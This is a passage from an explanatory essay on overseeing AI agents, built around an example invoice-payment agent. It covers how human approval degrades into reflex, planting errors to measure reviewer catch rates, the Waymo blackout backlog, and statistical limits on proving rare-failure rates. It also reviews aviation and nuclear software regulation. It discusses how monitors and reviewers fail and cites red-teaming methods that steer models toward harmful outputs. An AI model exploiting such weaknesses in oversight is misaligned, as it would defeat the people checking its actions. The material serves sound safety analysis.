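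Another of Yan's groups set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending money. This group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so it gives no more protection than the person's judgement at that moment.

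### Testing whether approval is real

The invoice company could measure its own clerk's reviews instead of using a catch rate from programmers. Hsu and colleagues look at how long reviewers take over each request, how often they edit proposals and how often they reject them, to tell real approval from reflex. They also check whether the screen names the specific thing the action will affect. "Approve payment batch 14?" would fail that check, while a screen showing the supplier, the amount and the date the account last changed would pass.

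*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt left out information they needed. One prompt asked for permission to run setup.py without showing what the code would do.

Approval times and rejections are easy to record but ambiguous. A clerk who approves a payment in two seconds can't have read the invoice, but one who takes five minutes may have been doing something else. A month without rejections could mean that the clerk wasn't checking or that the agent was right every time.

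Planting errors gives a clearer estimate of how many the reviewer catches. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting proposals that are materially wrong and using software to block any that the reviewer approves. Suppose the company plants four wrong payments a day for 25 working days, and the clerk catches 20 of the 100. The catch rate is about 20%, give or take eight percentage points, clearly below the 40% needed. The agent would take 125 working days to make 100 errors of its own, and the company might never discover the ones the clerk missed.

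The test can still overstate how well the clerk catches errors. Four planted errors a day raise the error rate from one in 1,000 to about six in 1,000, and people who expect errors look harder. The extra attention would help if the company kept planting errors, but it wouldn't last after the company stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what reviewers catch under their normal workload, since a clerk who spots everything on a quiet day may miss a lot at month end.

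The planted errors should also include difficult ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose each defect. Similarly, a clerk who catches every misplaced decimal point may still approve every payment to a thief's account.

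### The San Francisco blackout

Even a careful reviewer can't help if a request is stuck in the queue and never gets reviewed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. The assistant advises the car but doesn't drive it. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company set up these confirmations out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

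Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities regulator, says traffic signals first went dark at about noon. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble. Then, at about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

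Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them were in the affected area at some point, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, so reports of more than 1,500 stalled cars misread the filing, which counts stops. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic and erratic drivers.

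The failure had serious effects on emergency services, even though these figures make it look small. San Francisco's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline people needed to get stuck cars moved was overloaded at the same time as the line that carried the cars' requests for help.

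Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network between the cars and their assistants, but Waymo blames the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some cars were blocking others, so the order in which requests were answered mattered. A system that treats each car's request separately couldn't identify which car to free first.

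The confirmation step, which Waymo had added for safety, became a hazard once enough cars used it at the same time. Waymo responded partly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. It also has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

Even a prompt answer can be wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, according to the US transport safety investigator's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). Waymo had told Congress that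 its cars can reject an assistant's suggestions, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says this incident casts doubt on that claim. The decision rule has no term for such cases because it assumes that a reviewer can remove errors but not add them.

### Three thousand requests at once

The arithmetic of a backlog is simple. Suppose a company has 12 reviewers who need five minutes for each request, so together they handle 144 an hour. If 3,000 agents ask at the same moment, the last one waits

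3,000 ÷ 144 per hour ≈ 21 hours

and the average wait is more than ten hours. Answering them all within half an hour would take 500 reviewers. The 21 hours also assume that nobody else asks anything. If 100 ordinary requests an hour keep arriving, the reviewers have capacity for only 44 of the others, and the backlog takes 68 hours to clear.

Average demand is a poor guide to how many reviewers are needed, because one cause, such as a power cut or a failed database, can make every agent uncertain at once. The same 12 reviewers would seem like plenty on a normal day, when 100 requests an hour keep them busy about 70% of the time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports staffing on a similar scale, with about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. However, a question about a traffic light should take much less than five minutes to answer.

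Reviewers under pressure can clear the backlog faster by looking less carefully. At 30 seconds each, the 3,000 requests take about two hours, but the catch rate will probably fall just when something unusual is happening. A company could instead decide in advance which requests go first and how long the queue can get before the agents should stop taking on new work.

The harm also depends on what an agent does while it waits. A 21-hour wait does no damage for most invoices, but a car waiting in an intersection causes trouble within minutes. The invoice agent can therefore rely on human confirmation more safely than a car can, provided it sets the doubtful payment aside and continues with the others.

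### Approve every consequential action, or limit the agent

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that humans should supervise agents while they work, because nobody can list an agent's failures in advance, testing long sequences of actions is too expensive for most companies, and reviewing the finished output misses many errors. This argument is strongest for hazards missing from the company's list. For example, a clerk who has read in the newspaper that a supplier has closed down may question its latest invoice, even if no rule mentions closures. Some laws also require human oversight, regardless of its calculated benefit.

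Hsu and colleagues take the opposing view that tested limits can be safer than an unreliable person, and the decision rule shows how this could be true. On a €5,000 payment, a reviewer who catches 20% of errors reduces the average loss from €5 to €4. If the error rate stays the same and the company instead lowers the agent's cap to €1,000, the average loss on each payment the agent makes alone is at most €1, without relying on anyone's attention. Waymo's experience also supports this view, because many of its cars could have crossed the dark intersections sooner without asking.

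The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a person still has to approve the invoices above the cap, where review saves more. At an error chance of 0.001, even the reviewer who catches only 20% of errors saves €4 on average on a payment of €20,000. The views differ mainly on how many actions count as consequential. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends automating low-risk, reversible actions and keeping people for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. The amount at stake has to count as well, because these criteria, taken literally, send all 800 invoices to the clerk every day, since no payment is reversible. The evidence from coding agents suggests that the clerk would soon be approving them by reflex.

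The invoice company would do better to ask rarely. If the clerk sees only payments above the cap and those that differ from their orders, there might be ten a day, which would take fifty minutes at five minutes each. The clerk then has time to open the attachment and phone the supplier, and each request is more likely to contain a real error. Processing a few ordinary invoices by hand each week would help the clerk remember what normal ones look like, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests.

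Under this arrangement, about 790 payments a day go out without a person checking them first, so the company relies on its limits and its monitor for those. It should keep planting errors among the ten the clerk reviews. If the clerk misses most of the planted errors even at ten payments a day, the company can't rely on the clerk for large payments either, and needs a check that doesn't depend on vigilance, such as having the supplier confirm the amount before the money leaves.

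## What testing can show about rare failures

Before letting 790 payments a day go out without review, the invoice company might run a trial in which clerks check every payment for 25 working days. Suppose they check 20,000 payments and find nothing wrong. The agent could still have a fault that starts once in 100,000 payments and costs €600,000, the most the agent's limits allow it to lose in three hours. An agent with this fault has an 82% chance of getting through the trial without the fault appearing, even though the fault costs the company an average of €6 per payment.

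### The rule of three

If each action fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Drug-safety specialists use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For the invoice company, 20,000 payments without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at about one in 6,700. At 800 payments a day, the agent could still make a mistake about every eight working days.

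| Bound on the failure rate | Clean payments needed | Time at 800 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 18 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 15 years |

The agent is also unlikely to pass unless it is much better than the target. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5% chance of making 3 million payments without a failure. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%. After a single failure, the company would need about 4.7 million payments in total to support the same claim.

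Estimating a failure rate takes more data than bounding it. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a faster method, estimates that ordinary sampling needs about ten million independent runs to measure a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10%.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

One failure in a billion hours is the usual target for catastrophic failures of airliner systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

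Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If software just met that target, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail on one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers.

Programmers normally fix software when it fails, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether they could predict reliability from the rate of improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

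Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows during testing because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

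They also give a formula for a program that has never failed. If an observer starts with no opinion about the program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one in two, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if engineers built software this reliable, they wouldn't know until it had been in use for a very long time.

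In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made similar calculations for driverless cars, using American drivers' rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles the cars would have to drive.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
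| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is similar | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. In a month, the same fleet could cover the 1.6 million miles needed for crashes. Road tests are therefore much more useful for measuring common failures than deadly ones. Similarly, the invoice company can soon learn how often the agent misreads an amount, but not how often it sends a large sum to a thief.

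### What engineers know before the test

A company usually knows something about a program before testing it, and Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge, called the *prior*, with the test results. If the prior is strong, the conclusion can depend almost entirely on it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, someone must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

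*Conservative Bayesian methods* reduce this danger. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults, but makes no claim about how often it would fail if it had one. The program then handles k payments without failing. If u is the chance that a faulty version would have done the same, the chance of another k clean payments is

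(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

In the worst case, u ≈ 0.49 and the chance is about 97%, compared with 50% for an observer with no prior opinion. Even if the assessor is only 50% confident that the program has no faults, the chance is at least 83%.

This could work for the short program in the payment system that checks whether anyone has confirmed an account. It suits the language model much less, because nobody could defend 90% confidence that the model never makes a mistake. After the program fails, the assessor also needs more detailed beliefs about its failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that if the assessor specifies too few beliefs, one failure makes the worst case a program that fails almost every time. If the assessor gives probabilities for at least three ranges of the failure rate, later runs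 without failures can raise the assessed reliability again.

Researchers have adapted related methods to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model completes its next n tasks without failing, given an *operational profile*, a statement of how often each kind of task occurs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the idea to groups of agents. It tries 32 priors and reports the range of the resulting average failure rates. A narrow range means the choice of prior matters little, but the range doesn't account for chance variation in the test sample, so its top end isn't a safe upper bound.

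A supplier's past success is weaker evidence than it seems. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all n earlier products built with the same method met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful model releases in a row would give 11/12, or about 92%. The formula also assumes that the releases are similar, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

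### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli concede that testers can establish very high reliability for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

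If the invoice agent takes 30 seconds per invoice, 1,000 copies could process 3 million test invoices in 25 hours. But someone also has to judge whether each payment was right, as Butler and Finelli point out. At a minute per invoice, this would take one clerk about 25 years. The company could avoid this work by having a program generate invoices with known answers, but the bound would then apply only to invoices like the generated ones.

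*Importance sampling* makes failures more frequent in the test and then corrects for the increase. Suppose an agent pays a certain forged invoice once in a million attempts, and testers alter the model so that it does so once in ten. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, because the original model is that much less likely to produce it. If the altered agent fails 100 times in 1,000 runs, the original agent's estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. In practice, testers calculate a separate weight for each output from its probability under the two models.

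In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by adjusting the original's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the unwanted output becomes common. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had estimated independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one type of event, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to adjust the weights.

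This is a large improvement, but the estimates are still rough. For events rarer than one in ten million, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The two models were GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2, both tiny by current standards. The altered model may also produce some of the original's types of failure only rarely. The estimate will then usually be too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

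Other methods differ mainly in how they find the failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues steer the model's internal activity towards harmful answers. Yang and colleagues report that steering needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for probabilities around one in 10,000, but that it requires some existing examples of the failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues leave the model unchanged and use more of the testing budget on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

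Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed, so their method could estimate how often the agent pays one particular forged invoice, but not how many forged invoices will arrive or what they will look like. Deliberate attacks on the agent can find failures, but as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure doesn't show how probable it is.

### Near misses

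A company can also look for near misses. For the invoice agent, one near miss would be a payment request that the payment system refuses because nobody has confirmed the account. If the agent makes such a request once a week, the company learns about the problem long before a loss. But it is hard to know how many near misses correspond to one loss, since the payment system may be good at stopping one kind of error and fail to detect another.

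Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn a similar idea into a forecast. A model that answers a question safely once may answer it harmfully once in 1,000 attempts, so they measure this probability for each question. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the set of questions gets larger. For a probability p, they calculate a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

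and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger set.

Suppose the agent mishandles the riskiest invoice in 100 once in 1,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 once in 100 attempts. On this model, it will mishandle the riskiest in 100,000 in about 13% of attempts. Even if the company has not seen a wrong payment, it can expect to receive an invoice that the agent will often get wrong.

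When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. The questions were requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all now old. The method also assumes that questions asked in real use come from the same source as those in the test, which would no longer be true if a new kind of fraud appeared.

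Repeating every test 1,000 times is expensive, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the first results, and similarities between questions, to decide which questions to repeat. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends checking other early signs, including whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, an agent that pays an invoice in one run and rejects the same invoice in another needs attention, even if neither decision caused a loss.

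### Making a lower reliability acceptable

The company can also reduce the reliability it has to prove by lowering the cap on each payment. It pays about 200,000 invoices a year. Suppose it wants isolated wrong payments to cost no more than €20,000 a year on average. With a cap of €5,000, it can allow four wrong payments a year, or one in 50,000. Showing that rate takes 150,000 clean payments, or nine months of testing. With a cap of €1,000 and the same number of payments, it can allow one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean payments, or eight weeks.

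Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of a safety-critical system so that its software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

The error rates of an agent and a separate check can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. Showing that the agent requests a wrong payment at most once in 1,000 times takes 3,000 requests without an error. Showing that the check misses at most one wrong payment in 1,000 takes 3,000 planted errors, all caught. With independent errors, these 6,000 tests would support a combined rate of one in a million, which would take 3 million tests to show directly. But Littlewood and Strigini reject the assumption of independence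 even for programs written by separate teams, because an input that is hard for one program is often hard for another.

### When failures come in groups

Independence also matters when interpreting test results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run of a model as an independent trial and uses the results to predict failures during long use. The method is simple and its results are easy to compare across models, but 1,000 runs on one invoice are much weaker evidence about other invoices than one run on each of 1,000 different invoices.

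Survey statisticians correct for such grouping with the *design effect*, the factor by which it reduces the effective sample size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of actions in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of two actions in the same group. If failures are very rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second action fails given that the first did. For example, if a group is 1,000 invoices in the same format and ρ = 0.05, a wrong payment on one invoice means that about 50 of the other 999 are probably wrong too.

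For these figures, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. Three million clean payments then count as about 59,000 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in a million to about 50 in a million. To restore the original bound by collecting payments in the same way, the company would need about 153 million in total, which would take more than 760 years.

More varied tests need far fewer payments. If the company takes only ten invoices from each group, the design effect falls to 1.45, and about 4.4 million clean payments are enough. But those payments would have to come from about 435,000 groups, and a company with a few thousand suppliers may not have that many.

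The correction is approximate, and its most important input, ρ, is the hardest to estimate. A record without failures doesn't show whether failures would come in groups, so the company has to estimate ρ from near misses, milder errors or similar systems. If it assumes that ρ is zero, its bound on the failure rate could be far too low. With ρ = 1, each group counts as a single trial, and 3 million payments in groups of 1,000 show only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

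### Why an update restarts the count

All these calculations assume that the agent and its work stay the same. Strigini repeated this condition in 2025 when defending Kalra and Paddock's argument, in a message quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). For a car, the roads and the pattern of driving must stay the same, as well as the software.

Even a small repair can invalidate earlier evidence of a program's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. To be confident that the program is at least as reliable as before, engineers have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A new language model is a much larger change than a repair, since it can alter how the agent responds to every input.

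If the company changes models every three months, the agent makes about 50,000 payments before the count restarts. Even if none is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate falls only to about one in 17,000. With the design effect of 51, it falls only to about 3 in 1,000, which would allow more than two wrong payments a day.

A new tool can have the same effect without any change to the model. If the agent gains access to a supplier website, it will read pages that were not in the trial, and it may use them to justify payments it would previously have held. The work can also change on its own. In *SCARCE*, the failure rate depends on the share of users who are attackers. If forged emails become ten times as common and the agent is fooled by the same share of them, losses from forgery also rise tenfold.

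Earlier tests of the cap and the account check still count, because both are in the payment system. The company can also run the new model on old invoices whose correct outcomes it already knows, which takes hours instead of months. If it has kept 200,000 varied invoices from the past year and the new model handles all of them correctly, the bound is about 1.5 in 100,000 for invoices like those, before any correction for grouping.

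## How regulators approve software whose failure could be catastrophic

Finding out whether an airliner's software fails less than once in a billion hours would take 342,000 years, but regulators still have to decide whether the aircraft may carry passengers. They face the same problem with nuclear reactors and medical devices. Aviation regulators examine how the manufacturer developed the software. Nuclear regulators assume that the software will fail and ask whether the plant would remain safe. Medical regulators require more work when the possible injury is more serious, and they have recently begun to approve some later changes in advance.

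### Aircraft: how bad, then how often

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with the harm a failure could cause. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for airliner systems, a manufacturer goes through these steps:

1. List the ways each function could fail, alone and in combination with others.
2. Put each failure in one of five severity classes.
3. Look up how often a failure of that class may happen.
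4. Show that the design stays within that limit, and that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.
5. Develop complex systems and their software with a rigour that matches the severity.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
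| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such faults. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. An aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures could meet the limit for each one and still reach a total of one per million hours, the overall accident rate the regulators started with.

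The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft approved this way have had acceptable safety records. The agency doesn't accept the number alone, and a calculation of one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

Manufacturers must also assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is. The FAA treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under that rule, an invoice agent and a monitor that runs on the same language model would probably count as one part, so the company could not claim the monitor as a separate safeguard.

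A backup can also break without anyone noticing. Where manufacturers can't eliminate a dangerous hidden failure, they can check for it often enough that the rate at which it occurs, multiplied by the time between checks, is no more than 1 in 1,000. If the invoice company's payment hold broke silently about once in 1,000 days, the company would have to test it every day to meet that limit.

### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

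Limits like these suit parts that wear out, because engineers can count how often similar parts have broken. Software doesn't fail at random in this way, because its failures come from design mistakes. Developers traditionally found such mistakes through exhaustive testing, which the FAA still considers suitable for simple systems. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all their possible states. Manufacturers can instead use *development assurance*, planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code.

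The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which both American and European regulators use, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes its contents as objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that they have been met. The worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft determines the software's level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). Level A has 71 objectives, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. For many Level A objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

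Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, to show that the software does what it should and nothing else. At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the invoice company's payment system releases a payment only if the invoice matches an order, someone has confirmed the account, and the amount is within the cap. Four tests are enough, one in which all three conditions hold and one for each condition in which only that condition fails.

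Some summaries, including Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, list a failure rate beside each software level. Those rates are limits on how often the aircraft function may fail. Under DO-178C, a software level doesn't imply a failure rate for the software, and manufacturers can't use it as one in their calculations.

Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours, which is a known weakness of the method. The safety record of airliners is encouraging, but it covers software that engineers could specify in detail. The method also checks software mainly against its requirements, so it may miss errors in the requirements.

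### The pilot's response on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, and a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and it could activate again seconds after the pilots corrected it.

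The software met its requirements, but the safety assessment behind them was wrong. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, assuming pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. The FAA's ban on dangerous single failures applies only to catastrophic ones, so the rules allowed one faulty sensor to cause a failure classed as major.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had checked the assumption in a simulator by reproducing the movement of the tail surface, but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, the same fault also set off airspeed and altitude warnings and made the control column shake, so the pilots had several apparent problems to sort out at once. A congressional committee later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the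 result catastrophic.

The severity class therefore depended on a difference of a few seconds in how quickly pilots responded. The limit was one failure in 100,000 flight hours if they responded quickly, but it should have been one in a billion if they responded slowly. That limit is 10,000 times stricter and would have ruled out the single sensor.

A law Congress passed in 2020 led the FAA to ask for clearer documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. Manufacturers that rely on pilots to act should now verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if pilots act late or not at all. The FAA adds that a crew's response shouldn't replace adequate design.

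Part of the old weakness remains because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis may treat the pilot's action as successful, which amounts to assuming a catch rate of 100%. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it classed a forged bank account as minor because a clerk is supposed to notice it, without planting some forged accounts to test whether the clerk does.

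### Nuclear: assume that the software fails

A reactor's protection system usually has several redundant channels, so that one broken channel can't prevent a shutdown. If all the channels run the same software, one mistake in it can disable them together. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several components, often identical, fail from a shared cause.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how its staff should review this danger in Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9. In this document, the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), it accepts that nobody can fully test most digital safety systems or know all the ways they could fail. The review goes roughly as follows:

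1. The plant's owner rates how much safety depends on the system. A system that shuts down the reactor needs a more rigorous assessment than one that cools the control room.
2. The owner looks for grounds to rule out a common-cause failure.
3. If there are none, the owner assumes that the failure happens during each event in the plant's accident analysis.
4. The owner shows that other equipment or the operators could cope, that the consequences would be tolerable, or that the failure adds very little risk.
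5. The control room keeps separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, or the owner justifies an equally safe alternative.

Testing alone can't easily rule out the failure, because the tests must include every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. A device with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 combinations, which can form more than a billion sequences of three. The owner can also build different technologies into the system, provided they don't share a power supply, memory or anything else whose failure could disable both.

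If the failure remains possible, a backup can perform the same function or a different one that protects the plant. It doesn't have to meet the full standard for safety equipment, but the owner must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it. Operators can be the backup if a human factors review shows that they can act reliably and in time. Their controls should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail. To follow this rule, the invoice company would put its stop button in the payment system instead of sending the stop command through the agent.

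Sometimes the plant needs no backup because the consequences are tolerable. For events that engineers expect during a plant's life, any radiation release must stay within 10% of the NRC's dose guidelines, and the reactor's cooling circuit must remain intact. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline, but the containment must also hold. The invoice company could apply the same reasoning by assuming that its agent and monitor fail together all day. If the payment system still enforces the daily limit, the most money the company could lose is €350,000, and the owners can judge whether it would survive that loss.

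Common-cause failures can also make equipment act when it shouldn't, which the NRC calls *spurious operation*. Instruments on the equipment normally reveal this, but a partial activation can be worse than none. If only part of an emergency cooling system starts but the display shows that all of it has, operators may take longer to find the problem than if nothing had started. Similarly, a payment hold that stops half the payments but reports stopping them all could cost the invoice company more than one that obviously fails.

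### The 2023 route for low-risk failures

The NRC's 1993 policy on common-cause failures relied on realistic analysis of each accident, with a diverse backup where the plant needed one. On 25 May 2023 the Commission approved a revision that also lets applicants use risk calculations (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). If these show that a common-cause failure isn't significant, the plant may not need a diverse backup for it.

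The most cautious calculation assumes that the software fails every time it is needed. The failure qualifies as low-risk if it adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage and less than one in 10 million to the yearly chance of a large early release of radiation. If a plant needs the system once every ten years on average, the failure meets the first limit only if the rest of the plant prevents core damage in all but fewer than one in 100,000 of those events.

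The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected that assuming that failure is certain or very likely could skew the results, especially alongside cautious assumptions about fires. NRC staff disagreed in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, because there is too little experience to estimate the probability of these failures with confidence. Owners may use a probability below 1 if they can justify it. The industry's concern is still reasonable, since an unnecessary backup costs money and can activate by mistake, but an unjustified low probability would defeat the purpose of the analysis.

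The method depends heavily on the claim that the backup is really different. The NRC points to a published way of scoring diversity, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it can't justify a design on its own. Experiments have tried to measure how much protection diversity gives in practice. The newer route has a further weakness, because some plants' risk models leave out details of the software and the connections between systems.

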